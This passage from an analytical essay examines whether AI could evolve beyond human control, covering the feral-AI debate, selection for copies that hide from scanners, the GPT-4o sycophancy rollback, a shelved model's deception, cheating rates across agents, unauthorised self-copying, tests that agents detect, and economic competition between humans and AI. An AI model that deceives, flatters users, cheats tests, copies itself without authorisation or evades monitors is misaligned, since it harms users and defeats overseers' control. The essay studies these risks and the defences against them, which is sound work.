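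In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also question whether anyone is in charge of the breeding, since many people can cheaply copy and modify open-weight models. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever keeps people watching, and criminals may select for skill at attacks. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, even if the breeders want different traits. He notes that medieval crops and the old breeds of dog also arose without a central programme, and argues that varied tastes should push AI in many directions instead of towards one selfish type. He grants that some breeders will do harm, as cigarette makers did when they designed addictive products, but he attributes this to human motives. Whether the harm comes from human motives may not matter much to someone harmed by such a system, but it matters a great deal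 for prevention, because laws can deter the people who run a cigarette company but can't deter a virus.

### The comparison with antibiotic resistance

Antibiotics kill most bacteria in an infection, but any that resist the drug survive and multiply, so the drug spreads resistance. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports the paper's claim that imperfect attempts to control the reproduction of AI will similarly select most strongly for the ability to escape control.

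Suppose 10,000 unauthorised copies of an agent are running, and 100 of them can hide from a scanning program that finds and deletes 90 per cent of the others. After one scan, 990 ordinary copies and 100 hidden ones remain, so the hidden share has risen from 1 to 9 per cent. If the survivors multiply back to 10,000 and the scan runs again, the hidden share reaches 50 per cent. After a third scan it reaches 91 per cent, which leaves the scanner almost useless.

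Resistance spreads here only because the next generation descends from the survivors. A developer that controls copying can avoid this by making each new batch from a stored original whose behaviour it has studied, so that the hidden kind doesn't build up from one batch to the next. The comparison with antibiotics is therefore strong for AI systems that have gone feral but much weaker for a developer's own products, where it applies only if the developer builds new versions from the old ones that passed its tests.

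Boudry accepts the comparison for feral AI and thinks such systems will probably appear eventually, either by accident or because someone releases them. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey, but he admits one large exception, since humans drove several species of giant mammal to extinction. That exception is the case most relevant to advanced AI because it involves an unusually intelligent species. Boudry replies that feral AI would have to compete with other AI systems as well as with people, but this reply works only if the other systems are capable enough and stay loyal.

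Szathmáry helped develop the theory of major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single-celled to many-celled life, and the paper suggests that evolvable AI could bring another. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks praises the paper's analysis but does not think current trends are evidence of such a transition. He notes that AI systems are growing more complex and working in teams, but that such changes also happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

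### What each side concedes

Boudry published his criticisms in Quillette in May 2026 as the essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and PNAS later printed a shorter version as a commentary. The three researchers published their reply on 2 July. By then the two sides agreed on more than their titles suggest.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, stand by their warning but accept that AI may be only at the first steps towards uncontrolled evolution. They acknowledge that experts disagree about the size of the threat. They say the self-copying already seen in some AI systems did not evolve, but they think it could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

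In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that people will increasingly have to judge AI systems by their outward behaviour, because nobody fully understands how they work inside. The reply had argued that such testing can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees, but adds that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

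They still disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can kill people. He cites the countries that avoided nuclear power and burned more coal, and those that suspended a Covid vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although Covid caused more clots than the vaccine. But he is willing to consider a narrower principle for risks that are catastrophic and irreversible. That would cover the ban both sides support, so the dispute mainly affects broader and more expensive restrictions.

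They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that a deceptive AI system could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire new abilities, including self-replication. Boudry says that deception in the biological sense requires that the deceiver, or its genes, can gain from it. A moth whose wing markings fool predators leaves more offspring, but he thinks a deployed language model's future spread does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. An episode at OpenAI in 2025 shows that this last claim is too strong.

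### Who selected, and for what

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that users in small trials seemed to like the update.

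Users therefore did some of the choosing, by favouring individual answers that pleased them. In Price equation terms, their ratings acted mainly through transmission change, because OpenAI used them to alter the model's weights. Selection occurred when OpenAI decided to release that version and then to withdraw it. Pleasing people affected how many copies ran, so the model's spread depended partly on behaviour that misled its users. Hendrycks had warned in 2023 that rewarding models for saying what people want to hear would produce this result. The case also qualifies Cowen's reassurance that AI systems will evolve to please us, since what pleases people in the moment may not be good for them.

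However, OpenAI could reverse the change quickly because it controlled every copy. This was a breeder scenario in which the breeder corrected a mistake. If the company had published the weights, anyone who preferred the flattering version could have kept it.

By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release in October 2026 because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The reported problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Despite strong competition from other laboratories, OpenAI selected against the traits that step 3 predicts will spread.

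This is evidence that competition does not always override safety, but we do not know how a model that deceived people more skilfully would have fared in the same tests. Later models could also inherit some of the shelved model's traits if OpenAI built them from its weights or data, and the company would have to test for those traits again.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often AI agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. The rates differ enormously:

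| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All five models come from companies in the same competitive market, so competition has not pushed them towards a single level of cheating. Developers' choices probably explain much of the difference, but Google's two models also differ from each other, so which company made a model cannot explain all of it. The figures also don't support a simple link between capability and cheating, which one might expect if breeding for intelligence makes AI harder to control. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models, and they cheated least. However, five models are too few to settle the matter, and a more capable model might be better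 at cheating without detection.

The tracker shows variation, which is only one of Lewontin's conditions. To learn whether selection favours cheating, we would also need to know whether models that cheat more gain or lose users over time, after allowing for price and speed, and whether their successors inherit the tendency. A public tracker might itself make cheating a disadvantage, as a poor safety record is for an airline, if buyers start to avoid the models at the bottom.

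Two other kinds of event bear more directly on control over copying. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. An ecosystem scenario would require AI systems to do such things, but neither the tests nor the break-in is known to have produced a population in which inherited differences determined which agents spread.

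### Keeping copying under human control

The proposals from this debate mostly aim to keep people in charge of how AI systems reproduce. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want reproduction to remain under centralised human control, which has to be "absolute and complete". They base this on the comparison with antibiotics.

That standard may be impossible to meet for models whose weights are already public, because anyone with a suitable computer can copy them. A ban on releasing agents that copy themselves is narrower and easier to defend. People could still download and modify models, but a person would have to decide on each new deployment. The ban would not stop a determined criminal, but it would make ordinary developers responsible for preventing accidents.

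Hendrycks puts more weight on competition, because he thinks companies under enough pressure will make bad choices even if they formally remain in control. He wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aircraft, approving each product before it enters service, and he wants companies and states to cooperate closely enough to remove the competitive pressure. He would also withhold legal rights from AI systems for several decades, because rights would limit people's freedom to decide which systems continue. Withholding rights could wrong AI systems if they turned out to have interests of their own, so he also recommends not building systems that can suffer.

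No single safeguard needs to be perfect if several work together, which Hendrycks illustrates with slices of Swiss cheese whose holes are in different places. If each of two checks misses one dangerous agent in 100 and they fail independently, together they miss one in 10,000. But if an agent can recognise when it is being tested, it may pass both for the same reason, and the second check adds little. Ofria's digital organisms, which behaved differently in the test environment, would have passed any number of checks run in that environment. Safeguards that work in different ways, such as inspecting a model's internal activity and limiting which computers it can reach, are less likely to fail together.

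### Telling when breeding is turning into an ecosystem

Rana and Singh argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. One question on their checklist is whether a system could form a lineage. If one forms, the following questions help show who is doing the selecting.

| Question | Breeder scenario | Ecosystem scenario |
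|---|---|---|
| Who starts a new copy? | A person, or a process that a person can stop | The agent itself or another agent |
| Who provides the computing power? | A known customer or developer | The agent, with money it earned or access it took |
| What does the next version descend from? | A version that people chose | Whichever copies survived |
| What happens to a trait that people try to remove? | It becomes rarer | It persists if it helps the agent to spread |
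| What happens if people stop making choices? | Copying stops | Copying continues |

The last question is the most revealing because it shows which human choices affect which traits spread. If a company approves every new agent that its software proposes, its approval has no effect on selection, even though the company may appear to be acting as a breeder.

The change could also be gradual. An AI system could end up partly domesticated, like a house cat, if people still chose the underlying model while agents copied and revised their own instructions. The models would then fit the breeder scenario and the instructions would fit the ecosystem scenario, so an investigator would have to answer the questions separately for each thing that has descendants.

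Defenders can shrink a population of agents that are already copying themselves without permission by deleting copies faster than the agents make them. Suppose each copy becomes 1.2 copies in a week, counting itself. If defenders delete 10 per cent of the copies every week, the population still grows by 8 per cent a week, but if they delete 20 per cent, it shrinks by 4 per cent. The break-even rate is 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17 per cent. If defenders keep deleting more than that each week, the population will eventually die out, as long as nothing else changes.

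If defenders use the same methods with the same effort but the share of copies they delete each month falls, the copies may be evolving resistance, or a person may be releasing improved versions. The response should differ, because in the second case the police can look for someone to arrest. Records of descent like those Rana and Singh propose would help investigators tell which is happening.

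## Comparing what humans and digital systems need to keep going

Step 4 of the argument is that digital systems have an edge over humans because they need less upkeep. Machines do not eat, sleep or spend eighteen years growing up, but "less upkeep" combines four separate quantities: the resources needed to run an agent for an hour, the resources needed to make another one, the time it takes to produce a working adult or a working model, and how far the agent depends on others to survive. An agent can do well on one and badly on another. Mules, for example, eat less than horses of the same size, but they have never replaced horses because they can't breed.

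### Energy

A human body uses about 100 watts averaged over a day, which it gets from roughly 2,000 kilocalories of food. The brain uses about 20 of those watts. One current AI rack, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, draws 132 to 140 kilowatts, according to Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026). The rack is about the size of a large refrigerator and holds 72 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. Including its share of the rack's other equipment, each GPU uses nearly 2 kilowatts, about as much as 19 human bodies or 95 brains.

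This leaves out most of the energy that people use. Counting heating, transport and industry, the United States uses about 9 kilowatts per person, or 90 times what the body needs. By that measure, one rack uses as much as 15 Americans. But much of the 9 kilowatts goes to things people don't need to live, and the rack's figure excludes the energy used to make its chips. A fair comparison has to count the same kinds of energy use for both people and racks.

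A comparison of energy use also has to consider the task. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a human brain uses in about 43 seconds. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but that newer uses, such as video generation and agents, can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. A task that used 1,000 times as much energy as Google's typical prompt would use as much as a brain does in 12 hours, which is still less than a person's brain would use if the same task took them a week.

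The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use about 950 in 2030. World electricity consumption in 2025 was 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7 per cent of it. Their use averaged 55 gigawatts over the year, while the world's 8.2 billion people use about 820 gigawatts of energy from food. All data centres, including those that handle email and films, therefore use about a fifteenth as much power as human metabolism does. However, consumption by data centres that specialise in AI rose by 50 per cent in 2025.

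### What replaces food and sleep

Much of an AI system's upkeep consists of keeping its hardware cool, powered and in repair. The IEA compares the heat from one advanced server rack to the output of 30 gas boilers. Morgan Stanley estimates that the cooling parts for a GB300 rack cost about $50,000 (Tom's Hardware, *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack*). The power load of AI servers can also swing by more than half their capacity within a second, so operators are installing batteries to smooth the supply.

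Parts also fail. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. The individual chips were fairly reliable, since this works out at one interruption per six years of running a single GPU, but the run stopped often because it needed thousands of them to work at once. Software restarted it in nearly every case, and the run still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful work.

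A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, while hardware in use 80 per cent of the time runs for about 7,000, nearly four times as many. But operators usually expect a server to last around five years, so it runs for about 35,000 hours before it needs replacing, compared with about 72,000 hours for a person who works for 40 years.

### The cost of an hour

The hourly cost of running hardware is its purchase price divided by its total hours of use, plus electricity. Suppose a $300,000 server runs 80 per cent of the time for five years. That is 35,040 hours, so each hour costs about $8.60 before electricity.

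Data Gravity, a newsletter for investors, examined recent purchase orders and put the 2026 price of a GB300 rack at just under $5 million, or $5.68 million once installed and connected. Large buyers probably pay less. American industry pays about 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity.

| | Illustrative server | GB300 rack, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed price | $300,000 | $5.68 million |
| Hours of use in five years | 35,040 | 35,040 |
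| Hardware cost per hour | $8.60 | $162 |
| Electricity per hour | Not counted | $13 |
| Total per hour | $8.60 | $175 |
| Total per GPU per hour | – | $2.43 |

Machines use electricity instead of food, but electricity makes up only 7 per cent of the rack's total cost. The larger expense is replacing the hardware every few years, which humans do not have to do with their bodies.

Data Gravity also includes $318,000 a year for data-centre space in its estimate, which comes to $2.88 per GPU-hour. If the rack is busy only 60 per cent of the time, the figure rises to $3.84, because the purchase price is spread over fewer hours. Leaving a machine idle saves its owner very little, so the low hourly cost depends on steady work.

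### Why $2.88 is not a wage

The costs of AI and human labor are best compared per finished job, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking. The hourly prices, $2.88 for a GPU and $50 or $150 for a programmer, are not directly comparable because an hour of GPU time is not equivalent to an hour of work. A large model needs several GPUs to run, and those GPUs may serve dozens of users at once.

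Suppose a job takes a person ten hours at $50 an hour, or $500. An agent attempts it using 20 GPU-hours, which cost about $58. If the agent always succeeds and nobody needs to check its work, it is almost nine times cheaper. Now suppose it succeeds one time in four and a person spends two hours checking each attempt. Each attempt then costs about $158, and a success takes four attempts on average, so the job costs about $630. That is more than the person would cost working alone, and nearly two-thirds of it is for human labour.

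In July, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared the cost of human and AI labour using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two frequent contributors said that a 1 per cent improvement took them about 16 hours, which METR priced at roughly $2,500. METR then spent more than $10,000 on agents that tried to improve one of the contest's record-holding programs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no improvements that held up when rechecked. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, at first more cheaply than people could, but their progress slowed. Once the budget passed a certain point, about $3,000 at most, human labour was better value.

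Most of the money in METR's runs went on computer time for experiments, and a more efficient set-up would have cut the cost. The two better models are now out of date, and since they did far better than their predecessors, the crossing point has probably moved. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can be cheaper than a person for a small improvement and more expensive for a large one, so a single ratio of machine cost to wage can mislead.

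It is also easy to miscount the hours of human work that an agent replaces. METR's estimates of "time horizons" give the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this person is more like a new recruit than an experienced employee who knows the project, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a professional's day of work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asks whether agents manage longer tasks only because companies spend more on each hour of work. The answer is disputed, partly because analysts disagree about how to count the money spent on failed attempts.

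AI is already a large cost for some firms. The research company SemiAnalysis estimates that its spending on AI models is about 30 per cent of what it pays its employees. That spending was in addition to wages, however, and some of it bought work the firm could not have done before.

### Making another one

The greatest difference between humans and software is in copying. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in under 15 minutes, and the copy has every skill of the original, whereas a child has to learn to read from the beginning, however well the parents read.

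But the copy's owner needs hardware to run it. Each GPU in the GB300 rack has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least four of them. At the rack's installed price, four cost about $316,000. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income couple would spend about $234,000 on a child born in 2015 before the child turned 18, not counting the parents' time or public spending on schools. The GPUs can serve many users at once and can switch to a better model next year, while the child will probably work for decades and has a life beyond that work.

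Copying is therefore easy only while there is spare hardware. The number of copies can double in minutes, but once every GPU is busy, a new copy has to displace another program or wait for more chips. Training a new model takes months, while a human takes two decades to reach adulthood, and this affects how quickly a variant can spread. But making a chip also takes months, and building the factory takes years. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists other things that delay new data centres, including waits for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory.

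### Who keeps the machines running

Butler noticed in 1863 that machines could not reproduce without people, and this is still true. An AI agent that copied itself onto every computer in the world would still need people to build more computers. People mine the metals, build the power stations and replace the parts that fail. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Many chip factories are highly automated, but thousands of engineers keep them working.

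No population of AI systems could outlive humanity today. If people stopped working, most data centres would probably shut down within days or weeks, as power stations ran out of fuel and nobody repaired them. Humans depend on machines as well. If every data centre stopped tomorrow, hospitals, banks and food deliveries would be severely disrupted, and people would die. But the survivors could still grow food and raise children, as farmers did for thousands of years before computers.

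Humans could still lose control of AI systems that depend on them. Farmed wheat depends on people to sow it, and it has spread over much of the world because each farmer gains by planting it. Similarly, a company that earns money from AI has a reason to keep buying chips and electricity for it, whatever the effect on everyone else. Humanity as a whole could switch the machines off, but no single buyer of GPUs can make that decision for the rest. Dependence on people is therefore a strong objection to predictions that AI will soon replace humans altogether, but a weaker one to predictions that humans will lose influence.

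### The memory shortage of 2026

Demand for AI hardware has already made some ordinary goods more expensive. AI servers use the same kinds of memory chips as phones and laptops, and factories cannot quickly make more. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026), an Android Authority article, describes the December forecast of the market research company IDC. Supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average phone to cost 28.7 per cent more in 2026 than in 2025, and the price to rise another 16.5 per cent in 2027, to $682. It expects phone makers to ship 953 million phones in 2027, a quarter fewer than in 2025.

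Shipments are forecast to fall most for the cheapest phones. Makers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects only about 180 million in 2027. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that losing cheap models raises the average price even if no phone changes in price. IDC's figures imply an average of about $455 in 2025. If phones under $200 cost $150 on average that year, the others cost about $676. If those two prices stayed the same, the shift away from cheap phones would lift the average to about $577, roughly half of the forecast increase. The rise in the average therefore overstates how much more a buyer will pay for the same phone, but it also leaves out people who can no longer afford one.

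Forecasts like this can change quickly. In February, IDC (2026) expected phone shipments to grow slightly in 2027, but it now expects them to fall by 12.6 per cent. Its analysts have also warned of a "potentially permanent, strategic reallocation of the world's silicon wafer capacity" (quoted in Thurrott's *IDC Says Global Memory Shortage Could Tank PC and Smartphone Sales*). By December they expected some relief in the second half of 2028, although new capacity will probably go to AI first.

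The memory shortage is a contest between groups of human buyers, not an early case of machines outcompeting humans for resources. Companies run by people, rather than AI systems, bought the memory with investors' money because they expect other people to pay for AI services. Something similar happened around 2007, when American demand for ethanol fuel helped to push up the price of maize, and motorists outbid poorer people for the crop. Governments could change the outcome of the current contest by taxing data centres or subsidising phones.

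Someone who cannot afford a phone suffers the same harm whoever made the winning bid. The case also shows that AI can make life more expensive for people while still depending on them entirely. The shortage raises the cost of AI's own upkeep too. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that Nvidia's next rack will cost $7.8 million. Memory accounts for about $2 million of that, more than five times the cost of the memory in the GB300.

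### Hanson's economy of copied minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out what might happen if people could copy workers as easily as files. In his scenario, engineers scan individual human brains in enough detail to run them on computers. Each emulation, or "em", thinks and works as the original person would, and people can make any number of copies of it.

Suppose an em's work earns $50 an hour and the em costs $5 an hour to run, including its hardware. Anyone who runs one more copy makes $45 an hour, so people keep adding copies. As more ems compete for work, the wage falls until it reaches $5, when adding copies is no longer profitable. If it takes four times as many workers to halve the wage, cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Human workers who do the same jobs have to accept the same pay.

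Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about people in 1798. He expected that whenever wages rose above what a family needed to survive, the population would grow until wages fell back to that level. Industrial countries escaped this cycle, partly because their economies grew faster than their populations could. Ems would remove this protection, because an em can be copied in minutes, while a child takes two decades to raise.

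Hanson's conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- **Substitution.** Ems can do nearly all the jobs that people do, about as well.
- **Free copying.** The law allows copying, and enough ems or their owners agree to it.
- **Competition.** Many rival owners can supply equally good workers, so none of them can hold the price up.
- **Plentiful hardware.** Factories can keep making computers without a large rise in cost.

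The same reasoning applies to any worker that someone can copy, including today's AI systems, even though they are not copies of human brains. These systems meet its assumptions only in part, because agents still fail at many jobs, as METR found in its experiment, and the owner of a closed model can refuse to let others copy it and charge more than it costs to run. Even so, competition has had much the effect that Hanson's model predicts. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reports that the price of tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge for their models, fell sharply in 2026. He attributes this to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

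Over the same period the cost of renting GPUs rose, which makes the assumption about hardware important. When hardware is scarce, people who want to run more copies bid up its price. Running costs then rise towards the wage, instead of the wage falling towards running costs, and the profit goes to whoever owns the chips. In the example, if nobody could build more computers, the wage would stay at $50 and the rent for an em's hardware would rise until it took up nearly all of that wage. Human wages would fall only as fast as factories could add machines. In 2026 the price of AI's output fell while the rent on its hardware rose, and Phillips concludes that the industry is losing money. Investors are covering part of AI's upkeep, and they will not do so indefinitely.

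If hardware did become plentiful, and one GPU at $2.88 an hour could replace one worker, wages for that work would fall towards $2.88. An American who needs $20,000 a year and works 1,800 hours has to earn about $11 an hour, so even if comparative advantage left some jobs for people, the pay might not be enough to live on. Hanson expects humans in such a world to live on investments, which would grow very fast, and those without property, insurance or charity to be in danger. His model predicts that people will lose their income from work. Whether they also lose their lives or their influence depends on who owns the machines and whether the law continues to protect that ownership.

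### Which advantages hold up

| Claimed advantage of AI | Verdict in 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| It works more hours a year | Real | Too little demand to keep the hardware busy |
| A new copy needs no teaching | Real | Nothing likely, since it follows from copying files |
| It uses less energy | Conditional on the task | More efficient chips, or more demanding uses |
| It costs less per job | Conditional on reliability and checking | Better agents, or dearer hardware |
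| It can multiply quickly | Conditional on spare hardware | More chip factories and power stations |
| It can survive without humans | Missing | Robots that can mine, build, repair and make chips |

Software's two clearly real advantages are that it can use hardware around the clock and that its skills can be copied instead of taught. Neither has much to do with low upkeep. Both give a company a reason to choose software over an employee wherever the software does the job well enough, but they don't allow the software to keep running without the company, its suppliers and its customers. Anyone who argues that low upkeep will lead digital systems to replace humanity has to explain how the last row of the table would change, and why people would pay for the change.

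## Judging whether success means replacement, coexistence or merger

Step 5 of the argument is that if digital systems have an advantage, they will replace humans. The earlier steps do not imply this, because one kind of agent can spread without removing another. Grey squirrels, which need the same food as red squirrels, have replaced them in most of England. But rats, which live largely on what people throw away, have spread to nearly every city in the world without replacing humans.

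### Competition for shared resources

Biologists describe such cases with a pair of equations named after the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Let H be the number of humans and A the number of AI systems. K₁ and K₂ are their carrying capacities, meaning the numbers that the available resources could support if each kind had those resources to itself. The equations are

dH/dt = r₁H(1 − (H + αA)/K₁)

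dA/dt = r₂A(1 − (A + βH)/K₂)

The left-hand sides show how fast each population grows, and r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates when resources are plentiful. The number α is the effect of one AI system on humans. If α is 0.2, five AI systems use up as much of what humans need as one extra human would. Similarly, β is the effect of one human on AI systems.

The two kinds can coexist if each can still grow when it is rare and the other has filled its capacity. For humans this requires K₁ > αK₂, and for AI systems it requires K₂ > βK₁. The human population then settles at

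H = (K₁ − αK₂)/(1 − αβ)

and the AI population at K₂ − βH. Suppose that the capacities are 100 for humans and 1,000 for AI systems, and that β is 1. Humans can then persist only if α is below 0.1.

| Effect of each AI system on humans (α) | Humans settle at | AI systems settle at |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (each one helps) | 143 | 857 |
| 0 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.05 | 53 | 947 |
| 0.09 | 11 | 989 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1,000 |

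These numbers illustrate how much depends on the overlap in resources. They are not a forecast, because nobody has measured α for AI, and it is unlikely to stay constant.

The conditions for coexistence do not include growth rates, so fast copying brings AI systems to their final number sooner but does not push humans out. A larger AI capacity can push them out. If new power stations and chip factories doubled that capacity to 2,000, an α of 0.05 would be just enough to exclude humans. The outcome also depends heavily on which resources the machines use, since solar panels on farmland reduce the food supply far more than panels in a desert do.

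The equations also give AI systems a capacity of 1,000 in a world without people. Today that figure would be zero, because people build and repair everything the systems run on.

### Comparative advantage and the price of labour

In a market economy, people buy most of their resources, so a person's share depends on income, which for most adults means wages. People who expect wages to survive AI usually cite comparative advantage. Under this principle, two parties gain by trading when each does the work for which it gives up the least other output, even if one of them is better at everything.

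Suppose that in an hour an AI system can either write $100 worth of software or answer 20 customer calls worth $1.50 each. In the same time, a person can write $5 worth of software or answer 10 calls. The AI system is better at both jobs, but an hour on calls earns its owner $30 instead of $100. As long as there are too few AI systems to do all the valuable software work, owners will leave the calls to people, who can earn up to $15 an hour.

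Now suppose computing becomes so plentiful that anyone can rent such a system for $2.88 an hour, the earlier estimate for one GPU. The system answers twenty calls in that hour, so nobody will pay more than $1.44 an hour for a person who answers ten. People would still have a comparative advantage in answering calls and might have jobs, but their pay would fall far short of the $20,000 a year assumed earlier for living costs.

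A formal model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) shows the same pattern. It ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As automation advances, wages stay high as long as labour is scarce relative to capital, which includes the machines. Past a certain point, people and machines become interchangeable at the margin, and wages fall steeply to what a machine would earn for the same work. This can happen before machines are able to do every task.

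Economists who doubt that wages will collapse can point to two centuries of evidence. The essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* observes that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains why this might not continue. Earlier machines automated particular tasks and left people free to move to others, but a technology that could substitute for workers in all tasks could also do the new ones. Today's agents still fail at many jobs, so the historical evidence doesn't yet cover a technology of that kind.

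### Horses, owners and voters

People who fear replacement usually point to the horse. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had taken over their work. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that we still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Comparative advantage does not guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, just as it did not guarantee work for every horse.

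The comparison has weaknesses. Horse numbers fell because owners stopped breeding animals they no longer needed, whereas employers do not decide how many children people have. Horses also owned nothing and had no vote. A person with $400,000 invested at 5 per cent receives $20,000 a year without working, and the return may be much higher if AI makes the economy grow faster. Those who own little could vote to tax those who own a lot. If wages fell, people could then live on investment income or tax-funded payments, and nobody would have to go hungry.

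This reply is strong as long as courts enforce property rights and governments obey voters. The competition equations can't be used to predict whether they would keep doing so in an economy that no longer needed human work, because that depends on politics.

### Losing influence without a conquest

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures might stop serving people as AI takes over more human work. These systems have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does more of this work, leaders have less reason to care what people want. Losing influence in one area can also lead to losing it in another, as when companies that profit from AI spend the money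 lobbying for laws that favour more AI. This could happen without any AI planning a takeover, and each decision to replace a person can look sensible to whoever makes it.

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial precedent. Some of their governments raise little tax from citizens and give them little say, though Norway shows that a country with strong institutions can avoid this. One warning sign would be a steady fall in the share of public revenue that comes from wages, because governments would be losing one reason to listen to citizens. A more direct check is whether citizens can still overturn an AI system's decision.

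In *Instrumental succession* (2026), the geneticist Preston Estep describes a similar process within AI companies. In the usual account of instrumental convergence, an AI system protects itself and gathers resources to reach a fixed goal. Estep argues that current language models have no fixed goal of their own and serve the changing goals of millions of users, but that the companies controlling them already pursue these aims on the models' behalf. The companies guard the weights against theft, stop rivals from copying the models, improve the models' abilities and buy more chips and electricity. As they hand more of this work to AI, the capacity to pursue these aims gradually moves from people to the systems.

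Estep's main evidence is that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged at the company in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Meanwhile, the engineers moved from writing code to directing and reviewing it.

That figure measures who does the work, not who controls it. An architect does not lay bricks but still decides what gets built. Estep expects review to stop working once AI output is too difficult for people to check, which is plausible and testable. A company could plant faults in AI-written code and record how many its reviewers find. If the share they find falls towards zero while they keep approving changes, they have lost control of the code.

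Neither account needs natural selection among AI systems, so both could be right even if steps 2 and 3 were false. Estep grants that Hendrycks's argument has some merit, but he doubts that selection is the driver because several things that normally accompany it are missing or scarce in AI, including a regular source of new variation, large populations of variants, reproduction, and generations that live and die. This objection is strongest for the few models that large laboratories build and weaker for open models, which have many descendants. Selection could also act on companies, if those that delegate more to AI grow faster. That would spread a management habit, but no AI system would have gained ground by leaving more copies of itself than a rival.

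### When dependence protects people

In his 1863 letter, Butler expected machines to depend on people and therefore treat them kindly. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, test that idea with a mathematical model. The effect of each AI system on humans is a fixed number in the competition equations, but in Lo and Zhao's model it depends on how the systems behave, and selection changes that behaviour.

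In the model, an AI lineage consists of instances that share weights and behaviour. In each generation, an instance either spends all its resources on copying itself or uses a fraction c of those resources to provide a service to people. The second behaviour counts as "aligned", whatever the system's inner goals.

Each generation has a probability p of a shock, such as a failure of shared hardware, that hits every instance in the lineage at once. Instances then leave descendants only if something restores them. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately people direct their help to aligned instances. The lineage can also restore instances itself, and q is its capacity to do so divided by the human capacity.

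Helping people then works like insurance. It costs some copies in normal times but brings rescue after a shock. In the long run, the fastest-growing lineage is aligned in a fraction f of cases, where

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + q)/(2s − 1)

and f cannot go below 0 or above 1. The formula applies when s is above one half. If people help all instances equally, selection favours no alignment at all, because systems that do nothing for people get the same rescue for free.

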